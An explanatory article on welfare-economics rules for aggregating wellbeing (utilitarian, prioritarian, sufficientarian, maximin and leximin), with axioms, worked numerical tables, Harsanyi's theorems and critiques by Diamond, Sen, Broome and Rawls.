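# Utilitarian, prioritarian, sufficientarian and leximin rules for aggregating a population's wellbeing

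## How a rule turns many people's wellbeing into one ranking

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, an aggregation rule combines many people's wellbeing into a single ranking of outcomes. A tax reform or a new safety standard usually helps some people more than others and may leave some worse off, so comparing options requires weighing those gains and losses together. Utilitarianism, the oldest rule in wide use, ranks outcomes by total wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham popularised it in the late eighteenth century. Most of its rivals favour people with low wellbeing. Prioritarianism gives their gains extra weight, sufficientarianism gives precedence to people who do not have enough, and maximin ranks outcomes by the wellbeing of the worst-off person alone.

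Economists write these rules as social welfare functions, which are formulas that turn everyone's wellbeing in an outcome into a score used to rank outcomes. The collection *Prioritarianism in Practice* applies the priority rule to taxation, health, education and climate policy. In it, Adler and Norheim note that utilitarianism has shaped government practice for centuries, while prioritarianism has not yet done so.

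### What the rules work on

An outcome is a possible state of the world, or a simplified model of one, with enough detail to determine how well each person's life goes. For each outcome, an analyst combines each person's income, health, leisure, happiness and anything else relevant to wellbeing into one number. The outcome can then be written as a list of wellbeing levels, one per person. With four people, (1, 4, 9, 10) means that the first person is at level 1, the second at level 4, and so on.

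The number measures a person's wellbeing over their whole life. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) includes enjoyment, freedom from pain, health, length of life, autonomy, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships in wellbeing. The same people exist in every outcome being compared, so the question of whether adding people makes the world better doesn't arise. Most writers in this literature also count only human beings, and they generally admit that this is a simplification.

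An extra thousand dollars usually raises a poor person's wellbeing more than a rich person's, so a rule that is indifferent to the distribution of wellbeing can still favour a more equal distribution of money. Suppose a person's wellbeing equals the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. Two people with incomes of $1,000 and $9,000 then have wellbeing of 1 and 3, for a total of 4. If they split the money evenly, each has $5,000 and wellbeing of about 2.24, and the total rises to about 4.47. A utilitarian approves of this transfer only because it raises the total. The formulas below apply to numbers that already measure wellbeing. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* that analysts who use income instead are making an approximation.

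A list of wellbeing numbers leaves out who has which rights and how the outcome came about. Welfarism is the view that the list is all that matters. Blackorby and colleagues show that anyone who accepts two conditions, for every possible pattern of wellbeing, has to rank outcomes by their lists alone. The first is that two outcomes are equally good if every person is equally well off in both. The second is that the ranking of two outcomes depends on people's wellbeing in those two and not in some third. Under welfarism, freedom and autonomy count only through what they add to people's wellbeing. Many people reject welfarism, but few of them think that wellbeing is irrelevant, so the rules can still describe one part of their view.

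From here on, we also assume that the ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking covers every pair of outcomes, so either one is better or the two are equally good. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The wellbeing numbers must also be comparable between people, though different rules need different kinds of comparison.

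### Five principles

Economists test the rules against general principles, called axioms. Five axioms matter most here, and their definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025).

*Strong Pareto* requires that one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. So (2, 4, 8, 9) is better than (2, 4, 8, 8). A weaker version requires this only when everybody is better off.

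*Anonymity*, the formal expression of impartiality, requires that a ranking depend only on how many people are at each level of wellbeing, not on who they are. So (1, 4, 9, 10) and (10, 9, 4, 1) are equally good.

*Pigou–Dalton*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, requires that moving a fixed amount of wellbeing from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, count as an improvement. If the fourth person in (1, 4, 9, 10) gives one unit to the first, the result is (2, 4, 9, 9), which is better even though the total is still 24. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) uses a milder form, which requires only that such a transfer not lower social welfare. The utilitarian sum gives both lists the same score, so it meets the milder form but not the strict one, which is why the strict form is the one that separates the rules.

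*Separability* requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. If a rule ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5, 5), it must also rank (5, 5, 80, 30) above (10, 3, 80, 30), because in each pair the third and fourth people are equally well off in both outcomes. This is useful in practice because an analyst can ignore everyone a policy does not affect.

*Continuity* requires that a small enough change in people's wellbeing levels never overturns a strict ranking. If (3, 9, 9, 9) is better than (3, 4, 4, 4), then (3 − ε, 9, 9, 9) must be too when ε is small enough. Without continuity, a rounding error in one person's level can decide the ranking, however large the differences for everyone else.

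### The formulas

Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the wellbeing of n people. The sum rule gives an outcome the score

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

For a fixed population, dividing by n changes no ranking, so the total and the mean come to the same thing.

The priority rule transforms each number before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ).

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that every gain counts, and strictly concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly. If g is the square root, a person whose wellbeing rises from 1 to 4 adds one point to the score, and so does a person whose wellbeing rises from 4 to 9, although the first gain is three units and the second is five. This concavity is in addition to the diminishing returns to money, which the wellbeing numbers already include.

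Utilitarianism is a single rule, whereas prioritarianism is a family with one member for each g. Applied work mostly uses the power family, which needs positive wellbeing numbers:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and g(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

The inequality-aversion parameter γ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off. The slope of g at level w is w^(−γ), so a small gain to one person counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to someone twice as well off. At γ = 0 the two gains count equally and the formula is the plain sum. The gain to the worse-off person counts double at γ = 1 and four times as much at γ = 2. The logarithm is used at γ = 1, where the general formula would divide by zero, because its slope is exactly 1/w. For γ above 1, the power of w falls as w rises, but dividing it by a negative number makes g rise with w. At γ = ½ the formula gives 2√w, which ranks outcomes exactly as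 √w does. As γ grows without limit, the rankings approach leximin. The formula does not determine which γ is right, and researchers have looked for an answer in surveys and in government practice.

Maximin scores an outcome by its lowest wellbeing level, min(w₁, …, wₙ). Leximin also compares the lowest levels in two outcomes first, but if those are equal, it compares the second lowest, then the third, and so on until two levels differ. If all the levels match, the outcomes are equally good.

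A rank-weighted rule, or generalized Gini, sorts people from worst to best off and gives each place a fixed weight:

k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0,

where w₍₁₎ is the lowest level and w₍ₙ₎ the highest. Blackorby and colleagues describe a version with a single parameter δ, in which the person in place i, counting from the best off, has the weight i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. With δ = 1 all weights are equal and the result is the sum rule. With δ = 2 the weights for four people are 7, 5, 3 and 1 from the bottom up, and the ranking is the one that corresponds to the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality. As δ grows, the rule approaches maximin.

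Sufficiency rules need a threshold θ, the level of wellbeing that counts as enough. The headcount version scores an outcome by the number of people with wᵢ ≥ θ. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) treat this version as the core of the view in *Sufficientarianism*. The shortfall version replaces every level above θ with θ and then sums g over the results, so that only shortfalls affect the score. Some authors, but not all, break ties by looking at wellbeing above the threshold.

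### Four people under four policies

The table compares all the rules using one example, in which four people face a choice among four policies. The highest score in each column is in bold. The fifth column uses rank weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the sixth uses a threshold of 5.

| Policy | Wellbeing | Sum | Sum of square roots | Rank-weighted | People with enough | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
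| P1 | (1, 4, 9, 10) | **24** | 9.16 | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| P2 | (2, 4, 8, 9) | 23 | **9.24** | **45** | 2 | 2 |
| P3 | (1, 5, 5, 9) | 20 | 8.47 | 38 | **3** | 1 |
| P4 | (3, 4, 4, 4) | 15 | 7.73 | 36 | 0 | **3** |

The sum rule ranks P1 first. Moving from P1 to P2, the first person gains one unit and the third and fourth people lose one unit each, so the total falls from 24 to 23. The priority rule, which uses square roots, ranks P2 first because the first person's gain from 1 to 2 is worth 0.41 and the two losses together only 0.33. The rank-weighted rule also ranks P2 first, by a narrow margin. Maximin and leximin rank P4 first, where the worst-off person reaches 3 and nobody is above 4.

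The headcount ranks P3 first because it is the only policy that brings three people to 5 or above. Yet any rule that satisfies both Pigou–Dalton and strong Pareto must rank P2 above P3. Transferring one unit from the second person in P3 (1, 5, 5, 9) to the first gives (2, 4, 5, 9), which is better by Pigou–Dalton. Raising the third person from 5 to 8 then gives P2, which is better still by strong Pareto. The headcount falls from three to two at the first step and stays at two after the second. Alcantud and colleagues use a similar transfer to show that the headcount violates Pigou–Dalton. The shortfall version, with the same threshold and square roots for g, also ranks P2 first (7.89, against 7.73 for P4).

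The priority rule's top choice depends on γ. In the power family, P1 comes first when γ is below about 0.38, P2 when γ is between about 0.38 and 2.56, and P4 when γ is higher. No value of γ puts P3 first, because of the two steps just described.

Scores such as 9.24 have no natural unit, and economists often convert them into an equally distributed equivalent: the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. For the priority rule the recipe is to average g over the population and then undo g. In the power family this gives

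[(w₁^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / n]^(1/(1−γ)),

and at γ = 1 it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all the levels. With square roots, P1 has an equivalent of 5.25 and P2 one of 5.34. The means are 6 and 5.75. Under this rule, then, the inequality in P1 costs as much as taking 0.75 units from everyone in a population at the mean, and the inequality in P2 only 0.41. The economist Anthony Atkinson built his 1970 measure of income inequality on this gap. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, he took the proportional difference between mean income and the equally distributed equivalent, which would come to about 13 per cent for P1 and 7 per cent for P2 if the figures were incomes.

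Under the sum rule the equivalent is the mean, and under maximin it is the lowest level. Blackorby and colleagues prove that every continuous rule that satisfies weak Pareto has exactly one equivalent for each list, between the lowest and the highest level. Leximin is not continuous and generally has no equivalent. Leximin ranks P1 above (1, 1, 1, 1), because the second person is better off, but below (1.001, 1.001, 1.001, 1.001), and no common level ranks equal to P1. For the same reason no numerical score can represent leximin, which Adler and Norheim count as a practical drawback.

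### Which rule satisfies which principle

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rank-weighted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sufficiency, headcount | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sufficiency, shortfall only | no | yes | only if someone is below the threshold | yes | yes |
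| Sufficiency, shortfall with ties broken above the threshold | yes | yes | only if someone is below the threshold | yes | no |
| Priority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Maximin violates strong Pareto because gains to anyone but the worst-off person leave its score unchanged. It violates separability because, when an unaffected person is the worst off in every option, it ranks all the options equally, whatever happens to the others. Leximin violates continuity, as the example given for that principle shows. It ranks (3, 9, 9, 9) above (3, 4, 4, 4), but even the smallest loss to the first person in (3, 9, 9, 9) reverses the order.

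The rank-weighted rule violates separability because an unaffected person's wellbeing can change the ranks, and so the weights, of the people the choice affects. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, the list (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 50 and (10, 3, 5, 5) scores 47. If the last two people, whom the choice doesn't affect, are instead at 80 and 30, the scores become 175 and 182, so the second list now ranks higher.

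Adler and colleagues describe a trade-off between continuity and strong Pareto for the shortfall rules. A rule that ignores everything above the threshold is continuous, but it does not rank an outcome as better when people who already have enough gain more. Using wellbeing above the threshold to break ties restores strong Pareto but makes the rule discontinuous, since a tiny loss below the threshold then outweighs any gain above it.

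Only the priority rule has a yes in every column of the table, and with at least three people, any ranking of wellbeing lists that satisfies all five principles must be a priority rule. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin sets out what most of the principles contribute. Continuity and strong Pareto together ensure that some continuous formula represents the ranking. Separability forces that formula to be a sum with one term for each person, g₁(w₁) + … + gₙ(wₙ). Anonymity makes all the functions the same, and strong Pareto makes the common g increasing. These four principles still allow the plain sum, as well as a g that favours the better off.

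Pigou–Dalton excludes both. Under this principle, moving two people from different levels a and b to their midpoint is an improvement, so 2g((a + b)/2) must exceed g(a) + g(b). A continuous function with that property at every pair of different levels is strictly concave. The theorem requires at least three people because with only two, separability follows from strong Pareto and adds nothing. Adler and colleagues also note that adding Pigou–Dalton to the other principles makes anonymity redundant, since a rule that ranks every such transfer as an improvement, whoever gives and whoever receives, already treats people alike. The theorem does not determine how concave g should be. An almost straight g, which ranks most outcomes as the sum rule does, satisfies all five principles, and so does one so curved that its rankings are hard to tell from those of leximin.

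## The utilitarian sum and Harsanyi's two arguments for it

Bentham told his readers to add up the good that an act does to each person, add up the harm, and "take the balance". Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why anyone should add these effects instead of combining them in some other way. His followers mostly took the addition for granted too. In 1953 and 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published two arguments for adding, both starting from how a rational person ranks risky prospects.

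### Diminishing returns to income

The early utilitarians wanted a science of happiness modelled on the natural sciences. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, traces utilitarianism to Francis Hutcheson in 1725. By 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth hoped that a "mécanique sociale" based on maximum happiness would one day rank alongside celestial mechanics. In 1920 Pigou more modestly limited the economics of welfare to satisfactions that economists could relate to money.

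These economists used the sum rule to argue for more equal incomes, since an extra dollar usually adds less wellbeing as income rises. This added wellbeing is called the marginal utility of income. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds ten times as much wellbeing for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. Some governments now use such ratios as income weights in cost–benefit analysis.

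If two people turn income into wellbeing in the same way, and their total income doesn't depend on how they share it, the sum of their wellbeing is largest when they have equal incomes. The economist Murray Rothbard, who rejected this reasoning, described it in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* as the favourite demonstration of the "old welfare economics", which used it to defend progressive income tax. In practice, the total does change, because high taxes can discourage work and saving. A utilitarian therefore stops redistributing when the next transfer would reduce wellbeing through lost output by as much as it would otherwise add.

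### Robbins's challenge

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins attacked the assumption that economists can compare one person's gain with another's. A person's choices show how that person ranks the options, but not whether a dollar adds more satisfaction to a poor person's life than it takes from a rich person's. Robbins concluded that an economist who calls redistribution an improvement is making an ethical judgement rather than reporting a scientific finding.

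Many economists responded by relying only on the Pareto principle, which needs no such comparisons. But it cannot rank a tax that costs one billionaire a dollar and feeds a thousand people. Paul Samuelson, whom d'Aspremont quotes, compared stopping there to pouring a glass of water and then refusing to drink it.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people compare gains all the time, such as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Differences in enjoyment have causes, such as genes, education and experience, so in principle a single function could predict anyone's utility from their circumstances and psychological traits. Our estimates of that function are poor, especially for people from other cultures, but a comparison that is often mistaken can still be meaningful. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging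 how much pleasure admirers of very esoteric abstract art really get from it.

This is a good answer to doubts about knowing other minds, but it is less convincing about units, since we might have a psychology that predicted every choice perfectly and still not know whether one person's unit of satisfaction equals another's. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes up Edgeworth's proposal for a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. d'Aspremont reports a counterexample from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. One voter sees 99 steps of difference between two candidates, while another, who cares about a single issue, sees only one. Counting steps gives the first voter 99 times the weight, although the second may feel just as strongly.

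The sum rule requires comparing different people's gains and losses in wellbeing, but not their levels. Adding 100 to one person's wellbeing in every outcome raises every total by 100, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change.

### The impartial observer

Both of Harsanyi's arguments use expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. A prospect assigns probabilities to outcomes. Suppose we give Maya's best available outcome a utility of 4 and her worst a utility of 0. If a third outcome is exactly as good for her as a ¾ chance of the best and a ¼ chance of the worst, its utility is 3. We can then rank prospects by their expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

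The construction works if the ranking of prospects satisfies four axioms: completeness, transitivity, *independence* and a version of *continuity*. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two prospects never changes which of the two is better. This version of continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. The scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

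The 1953 argument asks what someone would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its premises:

- One policy is morally at least as good as another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would find it at least as preferable.
- The observer's preferences satisfy expected utility theory.
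- When the observer imagines being a particular person, with that person's tastes and traits, the observer ranks prospects as they are better or worse for that person. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.

Take two people, Maya and Tom, and two policies. Assume that the observer has already put their utilities on a common scale.

| Policy | Maya's utility | Tom's utility | Observer's expected utility |
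|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Under policy X, the observer has an equal chance of being Maya, with utility 4, or Tom, with utility 0, so the expected utility is 2. The same calculation for Y gives 2.5, so Y is morally better. With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each one, and so ranks policies by mean utility, and therefore by the total. John Rawls later used a similar veil of ignorance to argue for maximin, but he did not let the people behind it use probabilities.

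### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which needs no imaginary observer, applies expected utility theory both to what is better for each person and to what is better overall. The *ex ante Pareto* principle links the two. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that we can rank prospects overall by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

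A coin toss shows where the addition comes from. Each pair below gives Maya's utility and then Tom's.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Separate | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |

Maya has a half chance of 3 under both prospects, and Tom has a half chance of 2 under both. Each prospect is therefore as good as the other for each of them, and by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good overall. Write V for the overall utility of an outcome and set V(0, 0) = 0. Since the two prospects have equal expected overall utility,

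½V(3, 2) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(3, 0) + ½V(0, 2),

and so V(3, 2) = V(3, 0) + V(0, 2). The value of the joint outcome is the sum of one part for Maya and one for Tom.

Next we need the size of each part. Maya's utility of 3 means that this outcome is as good for her as a ¾ chance of 4 and a ¼ chance of 0. If Tom is at 0 in every case, ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking follow hers, so V(3, 0) = ¾V(4, 0). By the same reasoning, V(a, 0) is proportional to a for every level a, and V(0, b) is proportional to b. The result is

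V(a, b) = k₁a + k₂b,

with positive weights k₁ and k₂. The argument extends to any number of people. It assumes that outcomes such as (3, 0) and (0, 2) are possible, at least in theory.

The weights could still favour Maya over Tom. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's view that ruling this out needs no extra ethical premise, because an equal chance of being anyone already leads to the unweighted mean. That reply relies on the impartial-observer argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add anonymity, which requires everyone's utility to depend on wellbeing in the same way, apart from a constant that cancels out of every comparison.

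Someone who values equality has a reason to reject the first step. Under the separate prospect, one of Maya and Tom is certain to gain while the other gets nothing, whereas under the joint prospect either both gain or neither does. Under ex ante Pareto, this difference is irrelevant because it changes neither person's prospects. Rejecting the principle also has a drawback, since it means sometimes calling a prospect worse when it is worse for nobody.

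Both arguments also assume that the probabilities are known. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that people often have to decide without any idea of the probabilities, and its main theorem is an attempt to reach a utilitarian conclusion with less information.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's premises give no weight to fairness. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Maya and Tom would each gain one unit of wellbeing from it. We could give it to Maya or toss a fair coin for it. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good by anonymity, so the toss has the same expected value as (1, 0) for certain. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Tom a fair chance. If the toss reduced total wellbeing by even a hundredth of a unit, the sum rule would favour giving the dose to Maya without it.

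Diamond objects to independence as a condition on the overall ranking. Independence lets us replace (0, 1) in the coin toss with the equally good (1, 0), which makes Maya certain to get the dose. A person choosing only for themselves loses nothing by such a replacement, but here Tom loses his chance of getting the dose. Ex ante Pareto doesn't apply, because Maya prefers to get the dose for certain and Tom prefers the toss.

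The philosopher John Broome has defended expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. If Tom is treated unfairly when he gets no chance at the dose, then "Maya gets the dose by decree" and "Maya gets the dose by winning a toss" are different outcomes, and we can rank the second higher without violating independence. But a welfarist must then say that the unfairness lowers Tom's wellbeing even if he never hears about it. Grant, Kajii and colleagues instead revise the impartial-observer argument and arrive at a "generalised utilitarianism" that allows for fairness.

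A defender of Harsanyi can also object that Diamond's preference for tossing a coin seems to require him to keep tossing. Once the coin has landed in Maya's favour, the choice is again between giving her the dose and tossing for it. Diamond can naturally reply that Tom has already had his chance, but then the value of an option depends on what happened before, which Harsanyi's framework leaves out unless the outcome includes that history.

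### Do the utilities measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but disputed Harsanyi's utilitarian interpretation of it. In his view, the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Utilitarians add wellbeing, whereas the theorem adds numbers that represent how good prospects are for a person. Those numbers rank outcomes in the same order as wellbeing does, but the gaps between them may not match the gaps in wellbeing.

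Suppose that policy X gives Maya and Tom wellbeing of 16 and 0, and policy Y gives them 9 and 4. If each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, their utilities are 4 and 0 under X and 3 and 2 under Y, as in the observer's table. The sum of utilities is higher under Y, by 5 to 4, but the sum of wellbeing is higher under X, by 16 to 13. Harsanyi's premises are all true in this example, yet they support a priority rule with the square root as g.

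Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. It leads to utilitarianism if a coin toss between wellbeing levels of 16 and 0 is as good for a person as a certain 8, and to a priority rule if caution about wellbeing is correct and the certain 8 is therefore better.

The economist John Weymark made a related argument. Squaring all of Maya's utilities doesn't change how she ranks outcomes that involve no risk. If we squared everyone's utilities, we could add up the square roots of the new numbers and get the same overall rankings as before. In his view, the theorem's linear form reflects a convenient choice of scale and has no ethical significance.

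Harsanyi never accepted the distinction. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of wanting to choose policies as a utilitarian would while using terminology that hid this.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen formally. They begin with an observer who, as Bentham would, ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of an independent measure of wellbeing. They then assume that the observer can extend this ranking to risky prospects while satisfying expected utility theory and the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's ranking of riskless outcomes must also be given by a weighted sum of utilities. When people's wellbeing levels can vary independently, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's utility is a straight-line function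 of that person's wellbeing. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of wellbeing, though possibly with unequal weights.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the extension exists. It doesn't exist in the square-root example, because Harsanyi's theorem would then force the observer to add square roots of wellbeing, which contradicts the original ranking. So someone who thinks caution about wellbeing is reasonable will reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would reject it, and they offer the result as an answer to Sen, not as a foundation for utilitarianism.

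### The Bernoulli premise

A more direct way to close the gap is to add a premise that Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on risk. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives that person at least as much expected wellbeing. Expected wellbeing and expected utility then rank prospects the same way, which is possible only if utility is a linear function of wellbeing, so adding up utility amounts to adding up wellbeing.

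The premise is hard to believe as a claim about what is good for people, because it implies that a life at level 10 is worse than a coin toss between a life at 21 and a life at 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Anonymity and Harsanyi's other premises imply that a single attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality is the natural candidate because any particular degree of caution would look arbitrary. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also find it incredible that everyone should have to share one attitude to risk. A reader who agrees could equally take this implication as a reason to doubt the premises.

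Broome's main reply is that the objection assumes a measure we may not have. We can often tell that one life is better than another, but he doubts that we have a clear idea of how much better, apart from judgements about risk. If he is right, we can use those judgements to define the amounts, which makes Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition. A middling life would count as halfway in goodness between a very good life and a poor one when it is exactly as good as an even chance of either.

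Greaves develops this into a claim about language. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another has twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. She argues that "wellbeing" was probably indeterminate in the same way before decision theory, and that Harsanyi gave it a precise meaning. If we adopt that meaning and the other premises of his theorems are true, the theorems support at least a weighted form of utilitarianism. On her account, Sen's question is largely about words. She also objects that Fleurbaey and Mongin's independent measure is only a mathematical symbol unless it has a determinate meaning.

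Whether this succeeds depends on whether there is another good way to measure wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several. Health economists use the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match a large benefit to one person, but this method already assumes that benefits add up across people. In another method, respondents judge whether exchanging life x for life y is a bigger improvement than exchanging life z for life w. If people can make such judgments without thinking about gambles, their answers define a separate scale, on which Bernoulli's hypothesis could be false. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it rescues Harsanyi's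 interpretation.

The definitional reply also makes the conclusion less distinctive. If the numbers already reflect caution about risk, a policy that a prioritarian supports on one scale can have the largest sum on another. In the square-root example, the prioritarian and the utilitarian both recommend policy Y and disagree only about whether to call the numbers being summed wellbeing.

### People who turn resources into wellbeing poorly

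The sum rule can also lead to unwelcome results when nobody disputes the wellbeing numbers. In 1973 Sen described a disabled person who gets half as much wellbeing from any income as someone else. Suppose the two share $50,000. The non-disabled person's wellbeing is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars, and the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

| Division | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's wellbeing | Other person's wellbeing | Total |
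|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | $10,000 | $40,000 | 1.58 | 6.32 | 7.91 |
| Equal incomes | $25,000 | $25,000 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Equal wellbeing | $40,000 | $10,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

The disabled person is worse off even with an equal income, yet the sum rule gives them a quarter of what the other person gets. Diminishing returns favour equal incomes only when people benefit from money in similar ways. Here they only limit the inequality. Sen proposed the opposite principle, that a person who is worse off at every level of income should receive more of it. Even a priority rule may not satisfy this principle. With these numbers, the power family divides the money equally at γ = 1 and gives the disabled person more only when γ is above 1.

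A utilitarian can reply that many disabilities don't work this way. The sum rule gives each dollar to whoever would benefit most from it, and a disabled person can benefit a great deal from a wheelchair or a carer. Suppose instead that a disability costs $10,000 a year in care and equipment, and that both people benefit equally from any money beyond that. The largest total then comes from giving the disabled person $30,000 and the other person $20,000, which leaves them equally well off. The sum rule therefore helps disabled people when money can do enough to relieve their condition, but neglects those whose condition is severe and hard to relieve.

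Another reply appeals to the government's ignorance. The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that a government that cannot tell who benefits more from income should divide a fixed total equally, because that maximises the expected sum of wellbeing. This protects people whose difficulties are invisible but not someone whose disability is obvious, and the protection weakens as the government's information improves.

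Robert Nozick imagined the opposite case in 1974, a "utility monster" who gains far more from resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. Suppose the monster gains two units of wellbeing from every thousand dollars, however much it already has, and shares $50,000 with an ordinary person whose wellbeing is the square root of income in thousands. Total wellbeing is highest when the ordinary person gets $62.50 and the monster gets the rest. With a million ordinary people and at least $62.5 million to share, each would still get only $62.50.

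Utilitarians usually answer that no such being exists and that our intuitions about it are unreliable. Human beings get less and less from extra money, and Derek Parfit doubted that we can even imagine a life with as much wellbeing as the monster's. People who try may be picturing a greedy person whose real gains are small. A utilitarian can also accept that the monster should get nearly everything. Harsanyi's impartial observer would accept this, because someone with an equal chance of being the monster or any of the others has the highest expected utility under that division. If the numbers are right, none of these replies entitles the ordinary people to more than $62.50.

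## Maximin and leximin after Rawls, and how the worst off can absorb all resources

John Rawls objected to the sum rule because it allows large losses for some people whenever others gain more in total. In 1971 he proposed the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities are unjust unless they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Economists turned it into maximin and leximin, which can rank any lists of wellbeing levels. They also found that under maximin, a person at the bottom can have first claim on all resources while gaining almost nothing from them. This is the reverse of Nozick's utility monster, which gets everything because it gains so much from each dollar.

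### What the difference principle governs

Rawls ranked the difference principle below two other requirements. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and positions of power must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Once a society is developed enough for people to use these liberties, it may not trade them for economic gains. The difference principle applies to inequalities that meet both requirements.

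Suppose a society can choose among three economic systems, with these prospects for three groups:

| System | Unskilled workers | Skilled workers | Entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate incentives | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Strong incentives | 12 | 30 | 90 |

The difference principle selects moderate incentives. It justifies higher rewards for entrepreneurs only as long as those rewards pay for effort and training that also improve the prospects of unskilled workers. Rewards beyond that point are excessive.

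The numbers in this table are an index of *primary goods*, not of wellbeing. Primary goods are things Rawls thought people want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of their own worth. Two people with the same index count as equally well off even if one is much happier. Each column describes a typical member of a large group over a lifetime. Rawls suggested that the least advantaged group might be everyone with no more than the average income and wealth of unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median. The principle applies to basic institutions, such as the constitution, the market and the tax system, not to each decision people make within them.

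### The choice behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, class or aims in life. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, people behind this veil of ignorance could not assume an equal chance of being anyone, because Rawls thought they would have no basis for such probabilities. He compared their position to one in which it makes sense to follow the maximin rule for decisions, which selects the option with the best worst result. He illustrated the rule with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

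| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees at least $500. That decision also has the highest average if the three circumstances are equally likely, about $633 compared with $433 for each of the others, so Harsanyi's observer could choose it too. The two approaches select different decisions when circumstance 1, the bad one, is unlikely. If it has a one in ten chance and the other two are equally likely, the second decision averages $865 and the third $680.

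Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a poor guide to risky choices. He thought it reasonable when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst results of the other options. In his view, the choice of basic principles meets all three, since a utilitarian society might restrict some people's liberty to benefit the rest.

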